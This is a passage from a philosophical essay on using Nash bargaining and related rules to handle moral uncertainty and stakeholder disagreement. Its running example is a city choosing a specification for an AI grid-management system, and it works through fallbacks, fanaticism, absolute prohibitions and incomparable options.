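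A third candidate is doing nothing, which for the city means no deployment and is worth (7, 0). The fourth gives each party a share of the resources proportional to its weight, to use as it likes. If each side could run half the grid under its own favourite specification without affecting the other half, this would also be worth (5, 5).

The table shows what the Nash rule selects from each starting point. The fourth row adds Blackout, the specification that lets the system cut off homes. The residents rate Blackout at −90 and the operator rates it at 0.

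| Fallback | Value to residents, operator | Nash rule selects | Result for residents, operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst values on the Pareto frontier | 0, 0 | Bounded | 8, 8 |
| Draw, or half the grid each | 5, 5 | Bounded | 8, 8 |
| No deployment | 7, 0 | 3/4 Bounded, 1/4 Strict | 8.5, 6 |
| Worst values over all options, with Blackout | −90, 0 | Free | 0, 10 |

With Blackout on the list, Bounded gives the residents a gain of 98 and the operator a gain of 8, a product of 784. Free gives them gains of 90 and 10, a product of 900, so Free is chosen. The residents get their worst result among the original three specifications because everyone has measured their gains from a disaster that nobody proposes to cause. Blackout need not be as bad as −90 to have this effect. The result starts to move towards Free once the residents rate Blackout below −24, and it is Free for certain once they rate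 it −40 or lower.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would take each party's worst value only from options on the Pareto frontier, which returns the fallback to (0, 0). Like normalisation, this repair fails if Blackout is worth 11 to the operator, one more than Free, because Blackout is then on the frontier. The fallback returns to (−90, 0), and Free wins again.

A draw ignores Blackout unless it is somebody's first choice, but the company can falsely claim that it is. If the company says that Blackout is worth 11 to it, an even draw between Strict and Blackout is worth −40 to the residents and a claimed 5.5 to the company. Bounded then gives the residents a gain of 48 over the draw and the company a gain of 2.5. The Nash rule selects Free, so the company profits from a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out. Alice's theories can't make false threats, so this objection to the draw applies only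 to people.

The draw has other defects, which also arise in bargaining among theories. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, it is not well defined when a party has several favourites. Suppose the operator also rated at 10 a version of Free that warns hospitals before each power cut, and the residents rated that version at 3. The residents' fallback would then be 5 or 6.5, depending on which version the operator picked. The draw also puts risk-averse parties at a disadvantage. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a risk-averse theory that favours global health. That theory values a 60% chance of getting all the money no more highly than a certain 36% of it. If a draw is the fallback, the theory's representative will accept poor terms to avoid the draw, and health charities get about half the money.

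Doing nothing is a neutral fallback only if no party prefers inaction. In the trolley problem of Kaczmarek and colleagues, one theory forbids pushing George in front of the trolley. If the fallback is to do nothing, that theory already has the outcome it favours, so no deal can lead to a push, even if the agent has 90% credence in the theory that requires one.

### A market among moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to give the fallback its own justification. Their Moral Marketplace Theory is modeled on markets, in which people start with property and trade if they want to. The agent gives each theory's representative a share of her resources equal to her credence in the theory, to use as it chooses. Each representative ranks the possible uses of all the resources, including the other representatives' shares, as its theory does.

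Representatives may make contracts about how they will spend their shares, but two of them sign only if both expect to do better than by acting alone. Without a contract, each spends its share on its own favourite option. If several contracts would benefit both, the Nash rule selects one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version of the rule without exponents, so credence affects the outcome only through the size of the shares.

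The first case, Torn Up, is the donor's choice between deworming and soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming and 40% in the other, so without an agreement the representatives spend 60% of her money on deworming and 40% on soup kitchens. This split is worth 340 on the first theory and 260 on the second. Each further percentage point for deworming adds 4 on the first theory and subtracts 4 on the second. No contract could benefit both, so the donor keeps the 60 to 40 split.

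In Lloyd's example, the marketplace also gives the proportional split, unlike the Nash rule measured from each theory's worst result. If the health charities already have 60% of the money, any change in their share is worse according to one theory or the other, whatever the shape of the health theory's utility curve.

In the second case, Procreation, Jane's total utilitarian and anti-natalist representatives do trade. Each controls half the money she could spend on fertility, contraception or malaria nets. The table gives each outcome's value on total utilitarianism first, then on anti-natalism.

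| | Anti-natalist half goes to nets | Anti-natalist half goes to contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian half goes to nets | 3, 3 | −3.5, 6.5 |
| Utilitarian half goes to fertility | 6.5, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

The utilitarian representative does 3.5 better by funding fertility, whatever the anti-natalist representative does. The anti-natalist likewise does 3.5 better by funding contraception, so if they act alone they end up at 0 each. Both gain by signing a contract to put everything into nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that Toby Ord, writing about "moral trade", defended the same conclusion for separate people with different moral views.

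Unequal credences change the contract. With 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the fallback is 80% fertility and 20% contraception, worth 6 on total utilitarianism and −6 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would reject putting everything into nets, which would give it only 3. The Nash rule selects a contract with about 56% for fertility, 44% for nets and nothing for contraception, worth 6.9 and −4.3. Both sides do better than the fallback because the money no longer funds opposing programs.

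This case improves on a remark in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), an earlier version of the approach. Plant imagines that one theory wants to save lives and another wants a smaller population, and suggests that if the first had £1,000 and the second £1, the first might prefer to let the second slightly undo its work. That is true if the only compromise is for both to give up their favourite causes completely. But each could move £1 to a cause they both like, such as relieving poverty. Those two pounds would otherwise have cancelled out, so both theories would gain.

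### Earlier versions

Lloyd developed his property rights approach independently of Plant. In his version, the theories also own the agent's working time. Suppose Kathleen must choose a career and decide where to donate, and she is unsure whether global health or future generations should come first. If future generations mainly need researchers and global health mainly needs money, the representative for global health can sell some of its hours to the representative for future generations. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than the second representative's original share of her hours would have allowed. She works the remaining hours as a software developer and donates everything to global health.

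The trade can fail if climate research posts come only full-time, because the representative for future generations then has to buy all of Kathleen's hours and may not have enough money and future wages to do so. If the trade fails, Kathleen works as a developer throughout and divides her donations in proportion to her credence in each theory. Lloyd also uses a different rule from Kaczmarek and colleagues for sharing the gains from a trade. He uses Position Maximin because the Nash rule excludes theories that don't value lotteries at their expected choiceworthiness.

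Plant considers a harsher fallback, in which the representative of the theory with more credence overpowers the other. If the residents had 51% of the weight, the fallback would be Strict. They can't do better than Strict, so they would refuse every deal, and bargaining would give the same answers as "my favourite theory". Plant replies that each representative also owns a share of the agent's future resources, so one who overpowers the other today will find the other unhelpful later. This reply adds an assumption about what the representatives own, and Plant admits that adjusting the metaphor can change the outcome.

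Ownership also affects how much a person can be morally required to do. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car when a charity asks him to donate the money to save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense view on which giving is optional, but has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that he must give. MEC favors giving it all, because keeping the money might be gravely wrong. In the marketplace, the common-sense representative is content with either use of its share, so the Singer representative has nothing to offer it. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore conclude that George may give either everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view.

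The permission to keep the rest of the money is hard to reconcile with Pareto optimality, one of the four conditions taken from Nash, because giving everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the common-sense view. One person may want this freedom, but a city would have trouble explaining why it let the operator choose a specification that was worse for the residents and no better for the operator.

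### Choices that can't be divided

Many choices involve nothing the representatives could divide among themselves. For these choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the right to decide equals the agent's credence in that representative's theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

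Mining Safari, the case of the giraffes and canaries in a flooding mine, shows how this works. The outcomes have these values.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 |

With one ticket each in a lottery for the decision, the Singer representative expects 15 and the Kagan representative 7.5. Agreeing to block neither shaft, whoever wins, gives them 16 and 8, so both accept. The result is the same if they share the bricks instead of the decision. If each representative owned half the bricks and used them, all the animals would die, so the fallback would be 0 on each view. The Nash rule would still leave both shafts open, because the product of the two values is 16 × 8 = 128, compared with 100 for blocking either shaft.

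On the power grid, tickets make the fallback the same as a draw, (5, 5), and both sides agree to run Bounded whoever wins. If Bounded is unavailable, they have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose instead that the agent do whatever the lottery would most probably select, with all options permissible when they tie. A city with two equal sides would then learn only that it may choose Strict or Free.

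### What people could really do

When the marketplace is used among moral theories, nobody has to settle ownership beforehand. Alice already owns the £20 and can divide it among the theories' imaginary representatives without asking anybody. When people disagree over a specification, somebody usually owns the thing in question already. If the company owns the power lines and no law restricts which software it uses, the company makes the whole decision under the marketplace. If the city instead treats each side as owning half, it is making a judgement about fairness, even though it describes the split as property.

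The fallback can instead be the parties' real situation, in which stakeholders can rely on existing law, refuse to take part, or deploy a system without anyone's agreement. Suppose that without a deal the operator would deploy Free and the residents would sue to keep the old grid. If the residents have an even chance of winning, the fallback is (3.5, 5), halfway between the old grid and Free, and the Nash rule selects Bounded. If their chance is one in five, the fallback is (1.4, 8). Bounded then gives the operator no more than it already expects, so the rule selects a lottery with about a 59% chance of Bounded and a 41% chance of Free, worth 4.7 to the residents and 8.8 to the operator. If the residents have no chance, the operator gets Free. What the residents receive depends on the strength of their legal case, even though their interests are the same throughout.

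Poverty has the same effect. In a city whose grid is failing, going without the system might be worth only 1 to the residents. If the company could also earn 7 by taking its system to another city, the bargain would give the residents 6.5 and the company 8.4. Residents who most need a better grid would get a worse deal than those who already have a good one.

Parties can also change a real fallback. The operator in the original example could cut maintenance until the old grid was worth only 5 to the residents. Bounded would then give them a gain of 3, within the four-to-one limit, and the company would get 8 instead of 6. Moral theories can't damage each other's fallbacks in this way before a negotiation.

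At the other extreme, a party that is content without an agreement has more bargaining power. If the old grid is worth 6 or less to the residents, the Nash rule selects Bounded. Each unit of value above 6 raises the residents' payoff by half a unit and lowers the operator's by 2. At 10, the only deal left is Strict, from which the operator gains nothing, and above 10 no deal is possible.

With more parties, a single one can block every deal. Suppose a company selling home generators joins the talks and does better under the old grid, with its frequent power cuts, than under any of the specifications. Every deal would then leave the company worse off than no deal, so the Nash rule would keep the old grid, however much everyone else would gain and however little weight the company has.

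A developer of a software tool that simulates a moral parliament has reported this problem in practice. The results of Nash bargaining in the tool were very sensitive to the choice of default, and under plausible defaults true bargains could be rare. When the developers gave each worldview its own slice of the budget, each was usually happier with its slice than with any adjustment. Kaczmarek and colleagues reach the same result in Torn Up and count it as a success. But if the aim is to find compromises, such a default is a poor choice because most parties already like it.

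The same developer gave an example with two worldviews, one that cares about suffering everywhere and one that cares only about what happens locally. Measured from the status quo, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6, so the Nash rule selects B, with products of 24 for B and 20 for A. Measured from the worst possible outcome, A gives 10,002 and 12, and B gives 10,004 and 8, so the rule selects A, with products of about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B. The worldview that cares about all suffering gains so much from avoiding the disaster that the choice between A and B barely changes its gain, so the local worldview's preference decides the result, just as the residents lost influence when blackout was the disagreement point.

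### Choosing a fair fallback instead

One reply is to measure gains from a hypothetical fallback that treats the parties as equals, rather than from their real situation. This works well in the power grid example, where the fallbacks (0, 0) and (5, 5) both lead to Bounded and neither depends on who could afford a lawyer.

The two hypothetical fallbacks can lead to different outcomes. Suppose tighter limits made Bounded worth 9 to the residents and 5 to the operator. Measured from the worst values, (0, 0), the Nash rule still selects Bounded. Measured from the draw, the operator gains nothing from Bounded, because it already expects 5. The rule then selects a lottery with a 7/9 chance of Bounded and a 2/9 chance of Free, which gives the residents 7 and the operator about 6.1. The residents therefore have a reason to prefer starting from the worst values, and the operator has a reason to prefer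 starting from the draw. Treating the parties as equals doesn't settle which starting point the city should use.

A hypothetical fallback can also produce a deal that somebody would rather reject. If the old grid were worth 9 to the residents, Bounded would leave them 1 worse off than before. Alice's theories can't reject a deal, so she can use any fallback. For people, a hypothetical fallback requires an authority that can hold the parties to the result, such as a regulator with power over both. Otherwise, the residents would keep their old grid.

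The disagreement point sets both the minimum that each party must get and the zero from which the rule measures gains, but a city could use a different point for each. It could use the real fallback for the minimum and a fair one for the zero. If the old grid is worth 7 to the residents, Bounded then wins, because 8 is above their minimum and (8, 8) has the largest product measured from (0, 0). If the old grid is worth 9 to them, the best deal that meets the minimum is an even lottery between Strict and Bounded, which gives the residents 9 and the operator 4. Using the real fallback for both purposes would have given them 9.5 and 2. With separate points, a party with a good fallback can't end up worse off than that fallback, but the fallback raises its share only as far as the minimum requires.

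This still preserves existing power wherever a minimum applies. An operator that could lawfully deploy Free without permission has a minimum of 10, and only Free satisfies it. To lower that minimum, the city would have to change the law before the bargaining started. The generator company also keeps its veto, because its minimum is what it gets under the old grid.

### Leaving out the holdouts

The other reply is to exclude parties that reject every deal. The remaining parties can then bargain as usual, and in the power grid case they would settle on Bounded or something close to it.

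For one person, this means ignoring a moral theory because it ranks the fallback highly. Suppose that someone uncertain about morality chose a world with no future people as the fallback. An anti-natalist theory would rank that world above almost any bargain. But a theory's high ranking of an arbitrary fallback is no evidence that the theory is false. She would do better to choose another fallback, which she is free to do because nothing in the world fixes it.

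Excluding people is a more serious step because it removes the unanimity requirement, which made the bargain attractive by assuring each party that it would end up no worse off. If the others can exclude a party for objecting, it has less reason to join, and its objection may be a good one. The generator company rejects every specification because it makes money from power cuts. A resident on a home ventilator may reject every specification because a single mistake by the system could kill her. Both rate the old grid above everything on offer, and the Nash rule doesn't use the reasons that distinguish them.

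Excluding any party with less than a certain weight would remove both. The minority veto that Dong and colleagues use is a compromise that lets larger groups block more options. But one household among a thousand could block an option only if it preferred more than 99.9% of the options to that one, which is impossible on a list of three. The veto therefore protects minorities that are large enough, but it wouldn't help the person with the ventilator if she were the only one objecting.

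The city could first try adding options, as Choo and colleagues advise designers to do when no mixture satisfies everyone. A version of Bounded that comes with a battery for every home ventilator might satisfy the resident without making the others much worse off. The generator company would want money. If the city pays, other firms that profit from the old grid's failures will have a reason to join the talks and object, and the city will have to decide whether losing such profits gives anyone a claim to be consulted.

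## Very large stakes and absolute prohibitions

A bad specification could kill the resident on a ventilator, while the other parties could lose money or convenience. A rule that adds up stakes lets her decide the outcome even if her weight is tiny, and most people would approve of that. The same rule also lets anyone else with stakes that large decide the outcome, including someone whose claim rests on a belief that nearly everybody else rejects.

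Critics accuse MEC of this kind of fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Heiyau, who thinks that species makes no moral difference but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If her credence that they are sentient is one in a thousand, they count as much as 10¹⁶ creatures that are certainly sentient, roughly a million times the human population. Heiyau therefore spends almost all her time, money and energy on relieving insect suffering, even though she is almost sure this achieves nothing.

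### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that Heiyau has gone wrong. They compare her with a woman who is almost sure that only consequences matter, but who refuses to kill one person for a slightly better result because she can't quite dismiss the view that killing is gravely wrong. Many people would admire her restraint, even though her choice, like Heiyau's, depends on an unlikely theory with high stakes. Under a rule that ignored every unlikely theory, both women would have chosen wrongly.

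Nick Beckstead has argued that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.9% squared, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you will almost certainly die that night.

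If you would refuse one of the swaps however many years the devil offered, your theory is timid, because it lets a tiny drop in probability outweigh any gain. If you would accept them all, and you also think that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), you must prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas call such a theory reckless, which is close to what others call fanatical. The general proof works the same way. Unless a theory is timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly smaller probability, and a finite number of small steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero.

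Both timidity and recklessness have drawbacks. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid means putting an upper limit on how good things can get. Which act is best may then depend on events in distant parts of space and time that she cannot affect, because they determine how close the world already is to that limit. Being reckless means preferring any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas think their argument counts even more strongly against timidity when applied to suffering, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad when it follows many others.

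They also show that if an agent handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Even if Alice is almost sure that value has an upper limit, her 1% credence in a theory without one would determine her choices when the stakes are large enough.

A blog post written in response, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), argues that people can stop using the formal theory when it leads to paradox, as they managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable advice for Heiyau, who can notice that her conclusion is absurd and stop calculating, but it is less useful to the designers of an AI system that has to follow a written rule. They would have to specify in advance when the system should abandon the rule, and the rule combined with that condition would again be timid, reckless or intransitive.

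### A small group with enormous stakes

Suppose a group of objectors joins the negotiation over the power grid. They believe a machine must never decide whose power to cut without human approval. The objectors have a weight of 0.01, and the residents and the operator have 0.495 each. The objectors value Strict at 0 and the other two specifications at −1,000,000.

| Specification | Residents (0.495) | Operator (0.495) | Objectors (0.01) | Weighted sum |
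|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Free | 0 | 10 | −1,000,000 | −9,995.05 |
| Bounded | 8 | 8 | −1,000,000 | −9,992.08 |

Without the objectors' numbers, Bounded would beat Strict by 2.97, so the objectors get Strict if their loss under Bounded is more than 297. If their loss is a million, a weight of about three in a million is enough.

The Nash rule gives a very different result. With the fallback at each party's worst value, the objectors' fallback is −1,000,000. Take a lottery that yields Strict with probability s and Bounded otherwise. The residents gain 8 + 2s, the operator 8 − 8s and the objectors 1,000,000s. The weighted product of the gains is largest where

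0.495/(4 + s) − 0.495/(1 − s) + 0.01/s = 0

The solution is s ≈ 0.026, so Strict gets a chance of about 2.6% and Bounded gets the rest. If the objectors restate their loss as a billion, the solution doesn't change, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of each party's units. Equal range is also unaffected by the restatement, but it selects Bounded outright, with a sum of 0.79 against 0.51 for Strict, and gives the objectors nothing.

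Kaczmarek and colleagues count this resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of bargaining. Their example is a donor who is extremely confident that she should pay for malaria nets but has a tiny credence in a religion on which a rival charity saves souls from eternal damnation. Under MEC, that tiny credence can be enough to send the whole donation to the rival charity. In their marketplace, a religion with 0.1% credence determines how only 0.1% of the money is spent.

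That is a sensible way to treat a theory that is probably false. But the objectors' weight is 0.01 because they are few, whether or not they are right. Suppose they were patients who would die under either Free or Bounded. Their objection would still not change the choice under equal range, and the Nash rule would still give them a 2.6% chance of survival. We don't call an ambulance driver fanatical for holding up a hundred cars to save one passenger. A choice that looks fanatical when we weigh theories may show ordinary concern for the worst affected when we weigh people, provided that the large number measures a real harm. The city would have to check, because the number could equally reflect a conviction or a bluff.

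### When one per cent gets its way under the Nash rule

The Nash rule can also let a party with tiny weight decide, though for a different reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the condition for two parties and two options. Let a₁ be the majority's favourite, a₂ the minority's, and d the fallback. The rule selects a₂ outright if

w₂/w₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

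The first fraction compares the majority's loss from conceding with what it could still lose, after conceding, if the talks failed. The second compares the minority's total gain from getting its way with the part of that gain that depends on the majority conceding.

Suppose a city's power grid is close to collapse. A cement works with its own generators has a weight of 0.01, and everyone else together has 0.99. The works wants a guarantee of cheap power, which would leave the others 1 unit worse off. If the talks fail, the others lose a further 200, while the works runs its generators as before and is no worse off than under a deal without the guarantee. The first fraction is 1/200 and the second is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.005. The ratio of the weights is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which is larger, so the works gets its guarantee for certain. It would get it even if its own stakes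 were trivial, because the others would lose so much if the talks failed.

In milder cases too, the works' chance of getting its guarantee depends on the majority's extra loss from failure. If that loss were 0, the chance would be 1%. At 50 it would be 51%, and from 99 upwards the guarantee would be certain. The works must also have little to lose from failure. If the majority's loss is again 200, the works still gets its guarantee for certain when it would lose as much from failed talks as the guarantee is worth to it. If it would lose twice as much, its chance drops to 3%.

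Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the result unsurprising, since the majority has "a very weak bargaining position", but they say this is no comfort to anyone who dislikes fanaticism. They can't tell whether the condition holds in realistic cases of moral doubt, where the fallback is open to choice. For a city, the fallback depends on whether its old grid is about to collapse, which the city can't choose.

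A real fallback would also help the objectors. If they value no deployment at 0, the same as Strict, then any deal with a chance of Bounded leaves them worse off than no deal, and they can block it as the other holdouts could.

### Prohibitions that no number expresses

If the objectors really value Free at −1,000,000, they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of it in return for slightly more than 1 unit of something else they care about. Someone who thinks an act is absolutely wrong would refuse.

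MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which nobody may ever lie, whatever the consequences. On the second theory, it is also better to save more lives than fewer. If lying had a finite negative value on that theory, saving enough lives would outweigh it, which contradicts the absolute prohibition. The obvious alternative is to give lying a value of minus infinity. Its expected choiceworthiness is then minus infinity however small Doug's credence in the theory, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness would require him to let the ten people die.

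Infinite values also leave MEC unable to recommend anything. Doug should have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong, so not lying scores minus infinity too. For any act, we should have some credence that it is infinitely wrong and some that it is infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the consequences or giving such theories no more than infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. Giving a theory zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever support it, yet all of Doug's intellectual peers might come to accept it after long reflection. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that ordinary uncertainty about facts creates the same problem. There might be an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and whatever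 solves that problem will probably solve Doug's. They admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution, and the proof by Beckstead and Thomas is a reason to doubt that any solution avoids unwelcome consequences.

They add two suggestions specific to morality. One is to treat absolutist theories as rankings that don't specify how much worse one act is than another, and to combine them by the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Doug should then lie, because lying scores 0.99 and not lying scores 0.01.

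This can go wrong if the other parties also supply only rankings. In the power grid case, Strict gets 2 points from the residents, none from the operator and 2 from the objectors, for a weighted total of 1.01, while Bounded and Free get 0.99 each. The objectors still decide the outcome, because the rankings don't show that Bounded is nearly as good as each side's favourite.

The other suggestion gives each option a pair of numbers and compares the second numbers only when the first ones tie. On absolutism, lying to save the ten is worth (−1, 10), since any lie outweighs any number of lives. There are two ways to put utilitarianism on this scale. If the two theories value a life equally, the lives go in the second place, and the lie is worth (0, 9.9). If they count a lie as equally bad, the lives go in the first place, and the lie is worth (99, 0). MacAskill and colleagues find the first version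 more natural but would have Doug divide his credence between them. He should then lie if his credence in the second version is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. The method gives the intuitive answer, but it depends on a comparison that its proposers think is probably wrong.

Bargaining handles an absolute prohibition worse than a huge finite loss. Suppose the objectors regard every lottery that includes Bounded or Free as equally forbidden, however small the chance. A 2.6% chance of Strict is then worth nothing to them. Every option except Strict gives them no gain, and Strict gives the operator no gain, so every product is zero and all the options tie under the Nash rule. If the operator's fallback were even 0.1 worse for it than Strict, Strict would be the only option with a positive product, and the objectors would get exactly what they wanted. Kaczmarek and colleagues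 avoid this by considering only theories whose choiceworthiness has an interval scale, but a city cannot exclude stakeholders on the grounds that their preferences lack one.

### Options that cannot be compared

Some theories cause problems because they leave options unranked. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild from radical incomparability. Under mild incomparability, someone choosing a career may find that being an excellent clarinettist is neither better nor worse than being an excellent philosopher, yet prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to being a mediocre philosopher. Under radical incomparability, no gain in one kind of value compensates for a loss in another. Important decisions usually involve such trade-offs, so a radical theory ranks hardly any pair of options.

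One way to include these theories in MEC is to fill in the missing comparisons with numbers in every way consistent with the theory. One option is then better than another overall only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every such assignment of numbers. This works tolerably well for mild incomparability, but a theory with radical incomparability makes the options incomparable overall too.

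In one example, an agent has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving a hundred lives is worth 1,000,000 and curing another person's headache is worth 1. She has 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. One way of assigning values under that theory makes curing the headache worth a trillion and saving the hundred lives worth 1. Weighted by her credences, curing the headache is then worth about 100 million and saving the lives about 1 million, so she can't conclude that saving the hundred people is better.

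MacAskill and colleagues reply that there is no reason to put these invented numbers on the same scale as utilitarianism, and they equalise the variance of the two theories instead. Even if the radical theory's numbers favour the headache as strongly as possible, the headache's advantage on that theory is then about as large as the lives' advantage on utilitarianism. The lives therefore win, because utilitarianism has 99.99% of the credence and the radical theory has 0.01%. Christian Tarsney objected that a theory may value both pleasure and beauty, with no comparison between them, and still agree with classical utilitarianism about pleasure, an agreement that is ignored if the two theories are treated as having no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced, but they suggest that one could instead equalise the variance of pleasure and beauty within the theory.

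Incomparability causes less trouble in bargaining among people than among moral theories. A resident who can't weigh privacy against fewer power cuts can abstain from that part of the decision, and the city can still rank the options. Her weight represents her claim to a say, which she can waive, whereas Alice's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, which she can't waive on the theory's behalf.

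### Ranking theories in layers

Researchers in machine ethics have tried ranking moral theories by priority, which allows absolute prohibitions without infinite numbers. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) leave the choice and ranking of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system, such as its owners, its regulators and the people it affects. Several theories can share a rank, and a higher-ranked theory prevails over all those below it, however large their stakes.

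Kolker and colleagues' test case is a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. In the simplest version, waiting gives Hal a 16% chance of surviving until the delivery two hours later. If he steals, Hal and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4. They represent the law against theft as a true-or-false value, so any probability of breaking it counts as a violation. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks above the law, and waits if the law ranks higher.

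When theories share a rank, the planner compares plans by the regret they might cause. For each possible outcome of a plan, it checks under each theory whether a different plan would have avoided a bad result and whether this was foreseeable. It then adds up the probabilities of the regrettable outcomes, counting an outcome more than once if there are several objections to it, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

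In a larger simulation, with separate theories for Hal's interests and Carla's, the planner had Hal steal when the two theories ranked equally. When Carla's interests ranked first, it kept Hal at home, because any risk to her was unacceptable. Adding the absolute ban on theft at the same rank as the others didn't change the plan, but it raised the regret score from 0.109 to 0.237.

In these experiments, a theory's rank, not its content, made its requirement absolute. Carla's interest in staying alive was an ordinary utility, but at the top of the ranking it outweighed any benefit to Hal. A ban that tolerated no probability of theft became one consideration among several when other theories shared its rank. If the city ranked the objectors' theory first, it would choose Strict, as it did with the unscaled sum, and their weight of 0.01 would no longer matter. Kolker and colleagues recommend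 their algorithm only for small problems, because they expect its running time to grow exponentially.

### Requirements outside the bargain

The city could instead make some requirements constraints that every specification has to satisfy, and let the parties bargain only over the specifications that meet them. The case for this is clearest for the ventilator user. In a bargain, the parties may trade away any requirement, and under the Nash rule a handful of patients would get a 2.6% chance of the specification that keeps them alive. A constraint protects one patient as fully as it protects a thousand. A verifier can also check whether a system meets a fixed requirement more easily than whether a compromise was fair.

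Constraints can conflict, leaving no option that satisfies them all. Kolker and colleagues contrast their planner, which picks the least objectionable plan available, with an earlier system that treats a moral principle as a constraint and may find no plan that satisfies it. If no specification for an AI system is permitted, the system can't be deployed. That may be right when the system is dangerous, but it could harm a city whose old grid is failing.

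If the city accepted absolute requirements on request, the objectors' requirement would eliminate Free and Bounded, so 1% of the weight would again determine the outcome, this time with no number for the others to dispute. The operator could reply that having humans approve every action is absolutely unacceptable to it, which would eliminate Strict too. Everyone would have a reason to describe their preferences as absolute.

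No grid can meet a requirement of zero risk, either, because a ventilator user faces some chance of a fatal power cut under every arrangement, including the old grid and Strict. The city therefore has to state the constraint as a limit on probability, as the certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues describe can do. Somebody has to choose the limit, and choosing one chance in a million instead of one in ten million means accepting more risk to the patient in exchange for cheaper electricity. Stated this way, the requirement is still protected from the bargaining, but it is no longer absolute.

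One reasonable test of a proposed constraint is whether the city could grant the same kind of constraint to everyone at once. It could guarantee every household with medical equipment that no specification will knowingly cut off its power. If batteries for these homes lower the operator's utility for Bounded to 7.5, the Nash rule still selects Bounded. The objectors, by contrast, want control over how the city manages other people's power. The city can't give that control both to them and to a group with the opposite conviction, so their demand belongs in the bargain, at their ordinary weight.

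The objectors won't regard this test as neutral, because they think unsupervised machines wrong everyone. Other cases are harder to classify. Technicians who would have to disconnect homes on the system's orders are making a request about their own conduct, but the city could exempt all of them only if enough other people were willing to do the work.

Alice has less reason than a group of stakeholders to exempt a prohibition from weighing. If she treats a ban on lying as a constraint, she can never lie, even though she thinks the theory behind the ban is 99% likely to be false. Among stakeholders, constraints protect people from losing something that others have no right to trade away. A theory has no such claim on Alice, so she need not give an unlikely prohibition more weight than her credence in it warrants, if she can find a scale on which to measure that weight.

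## Settling requirements one by one or together

The parties to a specification for the power grid could bargain over each clause separately or over the whole document. Similarly, a person who is unsure about morality can deliberate about each decision as it comes up or about several together. Under the Nash rule, the two procedures can give different answers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small world is a description of one decision that leaves out the agent's other decisions.

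### Jenny's two choices

In their example, Jenny has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than supporting homeless people. Under common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and supporting homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, first under utilitarianism and then under common-sense morality.

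| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Each of Jenny's choices has two options, and the theories favour opposite ones, so if she settles the choices separately, the Nash rule has her toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on each theory. One time in four she kills someone and supports homeless people, which scores 18 points lower on both theories than letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

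If Jenny takes the choices together, she has four options. The baseline is −10, each theory's worst value on the Pareto frontier, and letting two die and reducing extinction risk yields a gain of 19 on each theory. The Nash rule selects this combination, and would do so whenever her credence in utilitarianism was between 5% and 95%. The combination follows each theory's recommendation on the choice that matters more according to that theory.

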